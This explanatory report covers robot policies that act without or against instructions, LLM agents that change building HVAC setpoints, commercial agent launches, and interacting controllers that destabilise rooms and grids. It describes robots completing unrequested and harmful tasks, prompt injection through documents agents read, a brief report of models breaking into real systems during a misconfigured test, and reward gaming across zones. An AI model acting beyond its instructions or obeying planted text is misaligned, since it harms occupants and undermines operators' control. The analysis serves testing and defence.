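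| Checkpoint | Completed the instructed task | Completed any task, empty instruction | Completed any task, "do something" | Completed any task, "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the team | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, official version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
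| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

With no instruction, π0.5 still completed one of the ten tasks in almost every episode. The usual score would have hidden most of this because it counts only the task that the starting state belonged to. π0.5 completed that task in only 9.0% of episodes, which makes it look as if the robot rarely does anything.

SmolVLA's low figures aren't reassuring either. With an empty instruction, its gripper went to the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. With "do something", it touched nothing in 153 episodes, but in those the gripper still typically moved about 42 cm from its starting position. SmolVLA was also the worst of the six models at following ordinary instructions, so its figures may be low because it was bad at finishing tasks it started.

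Each checkpoint had its own default behavior. Three of them most often put the bowl on the plate, and the official GR00T put it on top of the cabinet. The version the team fine-tuned (trained further on a small data set) usually went for the wine bottle or the stove, and it turned the stove on in 45 of the 200 episodes with no instruction. Since the scenes were identical, the default must come from the checkpoint and its training, and nobody could predict it by looking at the kitchen. A single trial would not reveal it reliably either, because when the team reran the GR00T checkpoints from the same state with a different random seed, the outcome matched in only 47% to 65% of cases.

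An instruction that named a feasible task determined which task the robot carried out, although instructions did not affect whether it started. When Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T checkpoints the instruction for a different task in the same scene, the checkpoints completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. With no instruction, they completed the same tasks in 3.0% and 5.0%. This fits the salad-dressing result. If each training scene has only one task, a network can do well without using the words, whereas with ten tasks in one kitchen it has to use them.

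This is clearest with impossible instructions. The team wrote six that named objects in the scene but described actions the robot could not perform, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither GR00T checkpoint held still in any of 400 episodes, and they completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0% of them. The team also asked the fine-tuned GR00T to act on missing objects, such as to open a refrigerator where there was none, and it completed a task in 63.5% of those episodes.

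The tests all took place in simulation, in one kitchen layout, and included no dangerous tasks. The evidence for impossible actions and swapped tasks comes from two checkpoints with the same architecture. The percentages would surely differ for a physical robot arm in a real kitchen. But the same cause would apply to any policy whose training data lack examples of waiting, so the fact that the policies started acting in all 1,200 episodes is more informative than the exact completion rates.

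### Three ways to keep the robot still, and where they fail

Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of every instruction. It stopped none of the six checkpoints. Three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success on genuine instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. A person would read the sentence as a condition on everything that follows, but the policies used it as more text for choosing a movement, and in most of them it only changed which unrequested task they carried out. The team tested only one wording, but nothing in the training data would have taught a policy to treat any wording as a condition.

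The second remedy was a gate outside the policy. At the start of an episode, the program requests two action chunks for the same image and random seed, one with the given instruction and one with an empty instruction. If they are nearly the same, the instruction has made little difference, and the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode. In symbols, the distance that Jang and colleagues describe amounts to

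$$d=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{\sum_{j}\left(\frac{a_{h,j}(\ell)-a_{h,j}(\varnothing)}{\sigma_j}\right)^{2}},\qquad \text{act only if } d>\tau$$

Here $a_{h,j}(\ell)$ is component $j$ of the movement at step $h$ under instruction $\ell$, $a_{h,j}(\varnothing)$ is the same component under an empty instruction, $H$ is the number of steps in the chunk, and $\sigma_j$ is how much that component normally varies. The threshold $\tau$ is based on the policy's own randomness. In each of 50 starting states, the team gave each checkpoint the same instruction ten times with different seeds and measured the distance between every pair of chunks from that state. They set $\tau$ so that 95% of those 2,250 distances fell below it.

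For the fine-tuned GR00T, the threshold $\tau$ was 1.179. The median distance was well below it for "do something" (0.227) and "xxx" (0.175), and well above it for genuine instructions (2.670). The gate held the arm still in 199 of 200 episodes with "do something" and let through 197 of 200 genuine instructions. It worked about as well on four other checkpoints.

On π0.5, the gate let through 34.0% of the "xxx" episodes. It also blocked 22.0% of genuine instructions, which cut success from 96.0% to 73.5%. The blocked instructions came mostly from three tasks, including the one π0.5 performs most often without an instruction. One would expect this from the formula, because if a robot puts the bowl on the plate by default, asking it to do so changes very little, and the gate treats a genuine request as an empty one.

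The gate probably also lets some impossible requests through. It measures whether the words change the planned movement, and "throw the bowl at the wall" may well change it. Jang and colleagues tested the gate on genuine, empty, neutral and nonsense instructions but not on impossible ones, so how often it would let those through is unknown. The gate also runs only once. An arm that is already reaching for something tends to continue whatever the words are, so a gate applied at step 75 would stop nearly everything. By then, 94.6% of the pairs of chunks for different genuine instructions were closer together than the threshold.

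The third remedy was to add the missing examples to the training data. The team fine-tuned GR00T again on 200 demonstrations, but gave each sample a 15% chance of having its instruction replaced by an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters. For the samples with replaced instructions, the correct movement was to hold still. The team repeated the training with three different random seeds. In 1,800 episodes with empty, neutral or nonsense instructions, none of the three new policies completed a task, and they touched nothing in at least 98% of the episodes. Success on genuine instructions hardly changed.

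Keeping the arm in place was harder. Across the neutral and nonsense inputs, non-starts ranged from 87.5% to 100% for one policy, from 25% to 81% for another and from 1% to 57% for the third, although the three differed only in their random training seed. The policies made tiny movements that added up. Moving about 0.17 mm per step in one direction produces a drift of 5 cm over 300 steps. The typical drift of the two worse policies was close to 5 cm, so their scores depend heavily on the threshold the team chose and are less reliable than the finding that the arm made no contact.

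Retraining did not help with requests about missing objects. All three policies started moving every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of episodes, about the same as before. They had learned to recognize blank or irrelevant inputs, but "Open the refrigerator door" looks like an ordinary task, and only the scene shows that there is no refrigerator.

| Remedy | Empty, neutral or nonsense input | Genuine instructions | Main weakness |
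|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Never stopped the robot | Little change in three checkpoints, lower success in the others | The policy reads the rule as part of the task |
| Gate | Held the arm in 96% to 100% of episodes for five checkpoints, 66% to 100% for π0.5 | Wrongly blocked 0% to 5% for five checkpoints, 22% for π0.5 | Needs testing on each checkpoint |
| Retraining | No tasks completed, but the arm often drifted | Little change | Missing objects still set the robot off |

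A simpler safeguard is to block all movement unless a command is present. Jang and colleagues calculated from their recorded episodes that this would have prevented all 188 unrequested completions by π0.5 under the empty instruction, but let through 180 under "do something" and 173 under "xxx". The block is worth having where an operator types or confirms each command, but with a microphone in a busy room, the presence of a command shows only that somebody spoke.

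### Teaching a robot to refuse, and pressure to start sooner

A robot has to compare a request with the scene before it can turn the request down as impossible. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model on pairs of ordinary instructions and instructions with a false premise, such as a request for an object that was absent. Their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act, teaches the model to detect the false premise, reply in words and suggest a plausible alternative. They report that the method improved detection of false premises by 97.56% over baseline models and increased successful responses to them by 50.78%.

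This uses training data, where the fault began, to address a problem the other remedies left unsolved. The data set is partly synthetic, though, and people can make many more wrong assumptions about a room than any list of missing objects covers. Jang and colleagues go further, arguing that the model that moves the robot should also produce, for every input, an explicit statement of what it is about to do and whether to start. They present this as a direction for research, and none of the six checkpoints has such a component.

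*Premover* (Park, Jeong and Gong, 2026) lets a robot start acting while the person is still speaking. On a real tabletop arm, this cut the average task time from 60.5 to 49.7 seconds without reducing success. A learned gate determines when the partial instruction is clear enough to act on. This is closer to an explicit decision to start than anything in the six checkpoints, but it addresses a different question because it assumes that an instruction is coming. The robot may also start too soon, since "Put the cup on the shelf" can be clear before the speaker adds "no, leave it".

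Carrying out harmful instructions is a separate problem from acting outside instructions, because someone requested the action. Karne and Balaji, cited by Jang and colleagues, found that π0.5 completed harmful requests no matter how explicitly the wording gave the reason.

### How a request becomes a changed setpoint

A language-model agent in a building has an advantage over these robot policies because it can also answer, ask a question or leave the equipment alone. Its output is text, and equipment changes only if the text includes a *tool call*, a structured message that names a function and the values to pass to it. But there are more steps between the request and the equipment, and an error can occur at each one.

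Take the complaint about the stuffy meeting room. The agent first has to work out what the person wants. It then looks up the room, the equipment that serves it and the latest readings, and makes a plan, perhaps to lower the cooling setpoint from 23 to 21.5°C. It issues a call such as `set_cooling_setpoint("VAV-3-12", 21.5)`, where VAV-3-12 is the name of the unit that regulates the air supply to one zone. The BMS accepts the new value. From then on the ordinary fast loop does its usual job and opens a damper until the zone reaches 21.5°C. (The function and the unit are invented for this example.)

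An occupant who calls a room "stuffy" may mean that it is too warm or that it needs more outdoor air. In many buildings, lowering the cooling setpoint also brings more air into the room, so an agent that mistakes a complaint about air for one about temperature can appear to have fixed the problem, and it will record the complaint as resolved.

Agents can also act on outdated information about a building. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*. They note that computer models of a building go out of date after retrofits, sensor replacements, setpoint changes and undocumented edits to the control sequence. An agent that relies on such a model, or on last year's floor plan, may reason correctly from wrong information,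 such as the layout of a room that has since been divided in two.

The step most prone to error may be identifying the right equipment. A building can have thousands of measurement and control points, with cryptic labels that vary by manufacturer. Language models help interpret these labels, but Neubauer and colleagues found that they are less accurate on complex equipment and naming schemes, and only partly recover which unit serves which space. If VAV-3-12 actually serves the office next door, the BMS will still accept a setpoint of 21.5°C because the temperature is reasonable. One room then stays stuffy while the other gets cold for no reason its occupants could guess. Neubauer and colleagues describe a similar fault in computer-generated building models as "executable but wrong", meaning that the file runs and gives plausible results but describes the wrong building.

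The tools available to an agent affect how far a mistake can reach. *OptAgent* (2026), a research framework for building operation, sorts its tools into 11 categories, with separate calls to query, select, update or remove buildings, HVAC systems and controllers. If one call selects a building and a later call updates it, a selection left over from an earlier request can send a correct update to the wrong building. Requiring the full name of the building and the unit in every call avoids this error but gives the agent more names to get wrong.

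Some errors come from the model itself. Neubauer and colleagues cite a study in which the same workflow gave different recommendations from one run to the next. In another study they cite, fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy at naming air-handler faults from 29.5% to nearly 100%, yet its reasoning about causes could still be wrong. A correct label is enough for a report that an engineer will read, but it is less reassuring when the agent also chooses the repair. The supplier of a hosted model can also update it without notice, so a building's agent may change its behaviour without any change at the site.

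Agents also read manuals, work orders and messages, and any of that text can affect what they do. Neubauer and colleagues warn of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document for the model to follow. An agent could also follow an outdated instruction that was legitimate when it was written. For example, a work order from last spring might have told a technician to "set supply air to 13°C for the test". An agent that finds that line while looking up the unit's history could treat it as current.

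Rules in the agent's written instructions are weak protection here too. Neubauer and colleagues conclude from the simulation studies of control that prompts alone cannot enforce limits on comfort, setpoints or equipment capacity. Fixed bounds in ordinary code do enforce them, but a setpoint within those bounds can still be inappropriate. In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a language model chooses a heating and a cooling setpoint for each of five simulated office zones every 15 minutes. The simulator accepts heating setpoints from 12.0 to 23.25°C. A heating setpoint of 12°C makes sense in an empty office at night, but the simulator would also accept it at ten on a winter morning when the office is full. Checking a proposed action against the state of the building before carrying it out can catch more of these cases.

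### What companies launched in 2026

Commercial agents with some authority over equipment arrived in quick succession in 2026. Most public information about that authority comes from the companies that sell the agents.

In March, Honeywell, a large maker of building and industrial controls, announced the commercial launch of Experion Operations Assistant, which uses language models to analyse a plant's data and warn control-room operators of impending problems, but leaves the operators to act (Honeywell, 2026). In June it introduced Experion Cognition, which the company says can "proactively act on behalf of the operator" to help resolve anomalies, as reported in SME Channels' *Honeywell unveils AI powered Experion Cognition*.

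Forge Cognition, for buildings, campuses and industrial sites, followed in October. Honeywell Technologies (2026), as the company now calls itself, describes agents that interpret operating conditions, simulate scenarios on a digital twin (a computer model kept in step with the real facility) and autonomously coordinate actions across the existing systems that Forge Cognition supports. Customers can choose a manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override the system at any time. One agent classifies building alarms so that fewer false ones reach operators. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) lists pilot sites including a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore and Vanderbilt University in the United States, but does not give the mode in use at any of them.

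A version for refineries and chemical plants is launching first at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria. Honeywell Technologies estimates that it will bring a gross benefit of more than $60 million a year there at full capacity, but the estimate rests on preliminary data and is not guaranteed. The company says the product helps translate insights into actions, while its listed functions include recommending corrective actions to operators. That description doesn't make clear how many changes the agents will make by themselves.

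According to Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026), the building-software company Willow offers Control Agents that act directly on equipment. They run functional tests and adjust equipment for schedules or occupancy, and each customer decides whether they may act alone or must submit recommendations for approval. Willow lists approval thresholds, human override, rollback of changes and a complete audit trail as safeguards. The platform also checks afterwards whether an action achieved its goal. These safeguards are sensible, but a rollback only restores a setpoint and can't undo the effects of an afternoon at the wrong temperature in a hospital ward. The announcement also reports savings of nearly $4 million in a year at Dallas-Fort Worth airport, but these came from resolved faults, deferred replacements and less unplanned maintenance, so they are not evidence about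 agents that control equipment.

The boldest claim comes from Noda, a smaller company in Washington, which says its platform finds problems, fixes them and verifies the financial effect "without requiring human intervention" (Noda, 2026). *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations* (Russo, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Kate Henningsen, told the Commercial Observer the technology had been only about 32% accurate a year earlier, but the article gives no current figure. Noda also reports that it has eliminated 80% of manual workflows across its deployed portfolio, which measures how much work people have stopped doing, not how often the agent was right.

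Standing permissions of this kind make uncommanded behaviour harder to define. Willow's website describes agents that read predicted occupancy and act to improve energy performance. If the prediction misses an evening event and such an agent lets the hall go cold, it does so without any instruction about the hall that evening, but with authority the owner has granted. As with the hot wing, whether this counts as uncommanded depends on the job the owner meant to hand over.

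Platforms that connect a simulated building to live controls need a reliable barrier between the two, because a command meant for the simulation could otherwise reach a real chiller. Cybersecurity testing provides an analogy, though not evidence about buildings. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real outside systems because a misconfigured test was connected to the internet.

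### Few tests on real equipment

Independent tests of language-model agents on working building equipment are scarce. Of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, four were pilots, and two of those described the same trial. None reported sustained operation. Fifteen studies dealt mainly with control, and twelve of them ran only in simulation. None gave a language model unsupervised authority over anything that directly affects safety, such as emergency ventilation or boiler shutdown.

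The review covers peer-reviewed papers up to March 2026 and leaves out preprints and vendor demonstrations, so it is not enough to judge how well commercial products work. One person did all the classifying. Even so, it would take a good deal of unpublished testing to change its overall conclusion.

The best live evidence comes from a Japanese project called Office-in-the-Loop, in which a language model issued HVAC setpoints for a real office over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. The model received heat maps of the office, sensor readings and comments from the occupants. Neubauer and colleagues report energy savings of 47.9%, far above the 9% and 13% from the chiller-plant trials. However, this figure comes from one office over a short time, with occupants' comments guiding the system throughout. The result shows that a language model can run an office's air conditioning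 under supervision, but it is a poor guide to what an unsupervised agent would save in a hospital.

Another study evaluated a language-model system for a hospital's chillers in a simulator calibrated to the plant, Neubauer and colleagues found, although it was presented as a field study. In the simulator, the system saved 1.9% more energy than an expert's policy. It took about two seconds per decision, which is fine for choosing setpoints every few minutes but much too slow for the fast, lower-level control loops.

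Other tests measure whether an agent handles requests properly in simulation. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) used 120 user queries. *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark for building engineering, describes a larger test with 1,320 HVAC instructions written in the style of four kinds of user. That test scores how accurately an agent translates the instructions into changes to a simulated building. *Buildrix* also notes that the earlier benchmarks do not compare agents with engineers on the same tasks, so an owner could not tell from a score of 90% whether the agent was better or worse than the person it might replace.

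Like the old robot tests, these scores record whether the agent did what someone asked, but not what else it did. An energy-savings figure would not reveal that the agent had also changed the setpoint in a room nobody mentioned. Jang and colleagues' method would transfer easily to a simulated building. A tester could send the agent blank messages, stray remarks and requests about rooms that do not exist, and count how many commands reach the BMS.

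## When several controllers act on the same equipment or grid

Some faults appear only when an agent shares equipment with another controller, and counting the agent's stray commands would miss them. An office floor can have dozens of controllers, and a street has a thermostat in every house. Each one can do exactly what its designers intended while together they cause problems in the room or on the power line they share.

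### Parts, wholes and the property nobody stated

Kopetz and colleagues separate the parts of a system (the lower level), such as two air conditioners, from the whole (the upper level), such as the server room they both cool. They call the behaviour of the whole emergent if it is of a new kind compared with what any part does in isolation, whether or not it surprises anyone.

Deadlock is one of their examples. Two booking programs each need exclusive use of a payment record and a seat record. If one takes the payment record while the other takes the seat record, each waits for the other forever. Neither program stops this way when it runs alone, so the halt is emergent, even though programmers have understood it since about 1970.

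Kopetz and colleagues expect emergence mainly in systems with a loop, where the parts change the state of the whole and that state then changes what the parts do. In a building, the loop often runs through air or water. For example, one unit dries the air, and another measures the drier air and responds. Designers can easily overlook such a link because wiring diagrams don't show it.

They also sort emergent behaviour by whether it helps or harms, and by whether the designers expected it. People connect systems for the expected benefits. Designers can guard against harm they expect, as they now do with deadlock, but they can't manage unexpected harm until someone has explained an example of it.

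Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* describes how a system can fail even when careful engineers have verified it. They verify every component, then verify that the assembled system has the properties P, Q and R, but it fails in service because it lacks a property S that nobody thought to require. In a server room, P might be "the air stays below 27°C" and S might be "no two cooling units work against each other". No single unit's specification would include S, because one unit alone cannot work against another. Engineers may also show that components A and B work together, and that A and C do, without noticing that C can disturb what passes between A and B. Rushby says this is why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

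Rushby suspects that the term "emergence" has little substance, and attributes these failures to ignorance about requirements, components and their interactions. For him, a behaviour stops being emergent once someone can explain it, whereas for Kopetz and colleagues it remains emergent. The disagreement makes little difference to plant operators. One line of algebra fully explains the next example, but a plant with the same fault would still be unstable.

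### Three sound controllers and an unstable room

Let $x$ be the distance of some quantity from its target, for example a room that is 5°C too warm. At each step, each of $N$ controllers measures $x$ and makes a correction that would reduce it by $kx$. The corrections add up:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-Nkx_t=(1-Nk)\,x_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_t=(1-Nk)^t\,x_0$$

The error dies away only if $1-Nk$ lies between −1 and 1, which means that $Nk$ must lie between 0 and 2. If $Nk$ is between 1 and 2, the room overshoots at every step, but by less each time. With $k=0.8$, the error in degrees develops like this:

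| Controllers | Factor | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Two | −0.6 | 5 | −3 | 1.8 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Three | −1.4 | 5 | −7 | 9.8 | −13.7 | 19.2 |

An engineer who tests any of the three controllers alone gets the result in the top row. In a real room the equipment would soon reach full power, so the temperature would keep swinging between two extremes, but the swings would stop growing. The requirement that $Nk$ stay below 2 is the missing kind of property that Rushby describes, because it depends on the number of controllers, which no single controller's specification includes.

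The instability also depends on timing. If the three controllers took turns, and each measured the room after the previous correction had taken effect, each would reduce the remaining error to a fifth of its size. After three turns, the original 5°C error would be down to 0.04°C.

Rooftop solar power provides a close analogue. An inverter connects the panels to the grid, and it can also raise or lower the local voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power (current that flows back and forth without delivering net energy). Under the common rule, called droop control, each inverter responds in proportion to the voltage error that it measures. Singhal, Ajjarapu and colleagues (2017), in *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration*, show that the voltages settle if every inverter $i$ satisfies

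$$m_i\sum_{j}|a_{ij}|<1$$

where $m_i$ is how strongly inverter $i$ responds and $a_{ij}$ is how much the voltage at $i$ moves when inverter $j$ changes its output. The sum runs over all the inverters, so a neighbour's new panels can push a correctly configured inverter past the limit.

The limit here is 1 instead of 2 because a droop inverter calculates its output afresh at each step rather than correcting its previous output. For $N$ identical inverters with the same sensitivity $a$, a disturbance $d$ gives $x_{t+1}=d-Nma\,x_t$, which settles at $d/(1+Nma)$ if $Nma$ is below 1. A stronger response leaves a smaller error but brings the network closer to instability, and Singhal and colleagues found it hard to satisfy both aims with fixed settings. In their simulation of a small network, closing a switch that connected another solar site made the voltage oscillate, even though the inverters'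 settings had not changed.

*Interaction Between Coordinated and Droop Control PV Inverters* (2020) reports a larger effect, also in simulation. Adding more autonomous inverters made the power system unstable above 70% penetration. Some inverters repeatedly switched off when the voltage got too high and then switched back on, causing further jumps in voltage.

### Heating and cooling at the same time

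Controllers can also work against each other without oscillation. Suppose an office has a heater set to 22°C and a cooler set to 21°C, and each delivers 2 kW of heating or cooling for every degree between its setpoint and the room temperature. If the room has no other gains or losses, it settles at 21.5°C, where the heater adds 1 kW and the cooler removes 1 kW. Each machine follows its setpoint, but together they heat and cool the room at once, which nobody asked for. Because the temperature is steady and within half a degree of both setpoints, the waste shows up only in the energy use.

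In data centres, computer room air conditioners (CRACs) can work against each other, which the trade calls CRAC fighting. ENERGY STAR's *Make Humidification Adjustments* describes two units standing near each other. The first measures high humidity, so it chills the air to remove moisture and then reheats it. The second measures low humidity, so it adds steam and then cools the air that the steam has warmed. The first unit's humidity reading then rises again, and the cycle repeats.

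Two units that control humidity in the same data centre can work against each other even when both of their sensors are accurate. Relative humidity compares the moisture in the air with the most that air at that temperature could hold, so it falls as air warms. If the air has a dew point of 50°F, the temperature at which its moisture would begin to condense, a sensor in a 65°F part of the room reads about 58% and one in a 75°F part reads about 41%. If both units have to keep humidity between 45 and 50%, the range most data centres used for years, the first dries the air while the second humidifies it.

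Sorell and Herrlin (2017), in *Humidity Control in Data Centers*, say that it was not uncommon for one unit to humidify while another dehumidified, and compare this to driving with one foot on the brake and the other on the accelerator. They recommend controlling by dew point, which should be nearly the same throughout a well-designed room, and leaving a wide dead band, a range in which neither process runs. With dew point limits of 42 and 59°F, both units in the example would do nothing. ENERGY STAR reports that one of BNY Mellon's data centres switched from relative humidity to dew point and cut humidifier running time from 80% to 20% of hours. Some of that reduction may have come from eliminating unnecessary humidification rather than from stopping units working against each other.

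Office heating and cooling can also work against each other. EDSL, a building software company, found substantial simultaneous heating and cooling in one building's logged data. It traced this to a dead band of only 0.5°C and to different setpoints in neighbouring spaces. UC Davis' *Thermostat Wars* explains that when one zone calls for more cooling, the central air handler sends colder air to every zone, and the other zones reheat it.

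A controller can save energy in its own zone by making neighbouring zones use more. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a two-zone building during five cold days in Indiana. An optimising controller let the first zone run cooler, which reduced its heating cost by $1.83. Heat then flowed in through the interior walls from the second zone, where an ordinary thermostat maintained the temperature, and that zone's heating cost rose by $1.21. The whole building therefore saved $0.62, about a third of the apparent saving.

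Khabbazi and Kircher prove that, when energy prices change slowly, the overstatement of a zone's savings, as a fraction of the true saving, equals the heat flow to the neighbouring zone divided by the heat flow to the outdoors, each per degree of temperature difference. A room with no outside walls has no true saving. Of 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings, 46 covered only part of a building, and none of those explicitly accounted for heat flow between zones when reporting savings. A learned controller whose reward counts only its own zone's energy would be rewarded for drawing heat from the neighbouring zone, because the reward omits the energy used to supply that heat.

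### Many buildings, one price

Electricity companies often charge less at night to shift demand away from busy hours. Suppose 900 homes each postpone half an hour of heating until the price falls at 22:00, and each heat pump draws 2 kW. If they all start at 22:00, their combined demand jumps by 1,800 kW. If the starts are spread evenly over 90 minutes, ten homes start each minute and at most 300 run at once, so the extra demand peaks at 600 kW. The total energy is the same and every household saves money either way, but none of the thermostats is programmed with the capacity of the cable the homes share.

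*Mean Field Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads as Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2025) simulates water heaters that face a high price from 8 am to 8 pm. The control algorithm heats the tanks to the maximum before 8 am, and by 8 pm most tanks are so cool that their heaters have to restart. Demand therefore concentrates just before and just after the expensive period. Giving different groups of customers different cheap hours smooths the evening peak.

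*Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (Müller and Jansen, 2018) describes experiments on the Danish island of Bornholm, where heat pumps in inhabited houses could be blocked by remote command. In one experiment, blocking 141 heat pumps for an hour cut demand by an average of 159 kW. The houses had cooled by the time the block was lifted, so most thermostats called for heat at once, and demand peaked at 128 kW above normal. In two other experiments, releasing 74 heat pumps at once produced a rebound of 64.8 kW, while spreading the releases over 45 minutes kept the rebound below 32.6 kW.

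The commands sent to these houses could block a heat pump but not start one, so after the release each house's thermostat determined when its heat pump restarted. The thermostats would play the same part in the rebound if the houses responded to a price instead of a direct command. Müller and Jansen predicted the average reduction with a median error of 6.7%. Their median error for the peak of the rebound was higher, at 22.9%, because the peak depends heavily on how closely the heat pumps synchronise.

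### What learning adds

The controllers described so far follow fixed rules. When controllers learn, each one's training data depends on how the others behaved at the time, and their behavior may since have changed. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*.

The room equation can show the effect. Let each controller learn its own strength $k_i$, and let $K$ be the sum of all the strengths. The error disappears in one step when $K=1$, so a controller that treats the others as fixed does best to make up the difference between $K$ and 1. If every controller moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way there after each round of data, then

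$$k_i\leftarrow k_i+\eta(1-K),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad K_{\text{new}}-1=(1-N\eta)(K-1)$$

This is the earlier equation with the learning speed $\eta$ in place of $k$, so learning settles only if $N\eta$ lies between 0 and 2. Take two controllers that each learned $k=1$ while alone in a room, and set $\eta=1$. Together they have $K=2$, and the temperature error changes sign at every step without shrinking. In the data each controller learns from, the other already makes the full correction, so both drop to $k=0$. Nothing then corrects the temperature, and after the next round both return to $k=1$. The temperature alternates between swinging and drifting, although nobody has changed the code. With $\eta=0.25$, $K$ goes from 2 to 1.5, then 1.25, and approaches 1.

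Real controllers have far more than one number to learn, but the example shows why a plant's behaviour can change on a day when no maintenance was logged. Even a controller with a frozen policy can start to perform badly because another one nearby is still learning. To its operator, this would look like drift caused by scale buildup or a worn sensor.

*Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts* (Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy, 2026) compared ways of running 25 simulated homes in a cold climate, each with a heat pump, solar panels and a battery. The homes had to keep their combined demand constant and stay between 20 and 24°C. The learned controllers trained on January data, and the test used February data.

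| Arrangement | Average error in combined demand | Typical hourly error | Time outside comfort band | Discomfort per home, degree-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fixed rules in every home | 42.3% | 74.6% | 14.1% | 27 |
| Each home learns separately | 24.8% | 61.5% | 17.5% | 47 |
| Homes train together, then act separately | 37.8% | 71.7% | 19.2% | 126 |
| One central planner | 8.8% | 56.7% | 24.8% | 106 |
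| Central planner for batteries, learned control of heating | 4.8% | 57.1% | 16.8% | 103 |

The separate learners missed the target by a quarter on average. Conflicting goals cannot explain this, because they all received the same reward, based on the whole district's demand and comfort. They acted without data on the district's current demand. Training the homes' learners together did not help in this test, although researchers often propose it as a solution to non-stationarity.

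Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the arrangement in the last row gives the best balance. That arrangement has the smallest average error, but its hourly errors are as large as the central planner's, and its homes accumulated more than twice as much discomfort as homes whose controllers learned separately. The central planner had perfect forecasts, which no real planner would have, and it concentrated its adjustments on a few homes. Coordination can prevent a bad result for the district and still leave some households cold.

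All the learned policies stayed frozen during the February test, so the results measure how separately trained policies work together and provide little evidence about policies that keep adapting to each other in service. There is even less evidence from real buildings. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a field deployment of reinforcement learning in 13 buildings on a district heating network, which reduced peaks and energy use while keeping the buildings comfortable. They also cite simulations in which training became less stable as the number of buildings grew.

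Some studies make the learning problem easier by keeping part of the environment fixed. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026), which trains agents to trade energy locally, keeps the grid operator's price schedule the same in every episode so that the agents have a stable basis for learning. They would lose that basis if the operator changed its prices in response to their actions.

### Remedies, and who could apply them

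The most direct remedy is to give each shared quantity a single controller, which brings $N$ back to 1. The last arrangement in the table partly does this by using one planner for all the batteries. In *MuFlex* (2025), one RL agent manages four simulated office buildings and cuts their combined peak demand on a test day by nearly 12%.

Central control needs constant communication, so some proposals coordinate only the controllers' settings. *Incremental Volt/Var Control for Distribution Networks via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Colot, Perotti and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that calculates how strongly each inverter on a network should respond, taking all the inverters together, and broadcasts the results. Each inverter then works alone. The calculation limits how often the voltage may leave its safe range. It would presumably need repeating whenever someone adds a large solar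 installation.

Coordination has also worked on a real, though small, power line. *From droop to optimality* (2023) describes a test in Roskilde, Denmark, with a power source at the end of a long line and two other devices that helped regulate the voltage. The line reached its voltage limit at 10.16 kW under ordinary droop control, but carried 11.23 kW with coordinated control.

Learned controllers can also train under a shared limit. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), simulated buildings learn to keep their total use of grid power below a cap. The cap applies to average use, so a brief peak like the one at 22:00 could still occur without breaking it.

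Another approach is to run the controllers at different speeds. Singhal and colleagues use a fast loop to adjust each inverter's output and a slower one that changes the inverter's settings only after the fast loop has settled, to avoid overcorrection. In a chiller plant, a learned supervisor that changes setpoints every five minutes is similarly separated from loops that settle in seconds, but two learned supervisors on the same five-minute schedule would not be separated from each other.

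Limiting the rate of change only partly solves the problem. Suppose each of the three unstable controllers can change the room's temperature by at most 0.5°C per step. The error falls from 5°C to 3.5, 2 and 0.5°C, then keeps alternating between −0.7 and 0.8°C. The limit makes a dangerous swing tolerable, but the controllers still work against each other and the equipment wears out faster. In *Emergence in cyber-physical systems*, Tyszberowicz and Faitelson (2020) suggest more broadly limiting how much energy and information the parts can exchange, and say that this needs further research.

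Engineers can also simulate all the controllers together before installing them, which would have exposed most of the problems described above. But a simulation includes only the connections its builders thought of. Rushby notes that strictly separated computers can still affect one another through the physical plant, and cites the tyres and fuel tanks of Concorde. Similarly, a joint model of two air conditioners would miss the problem if it left out the air between them. Tyszberowicz and Faitelson add that no general procedure can predict emergence in every possible system, although engineers can still analyse a particular one, as they can with the room equation.

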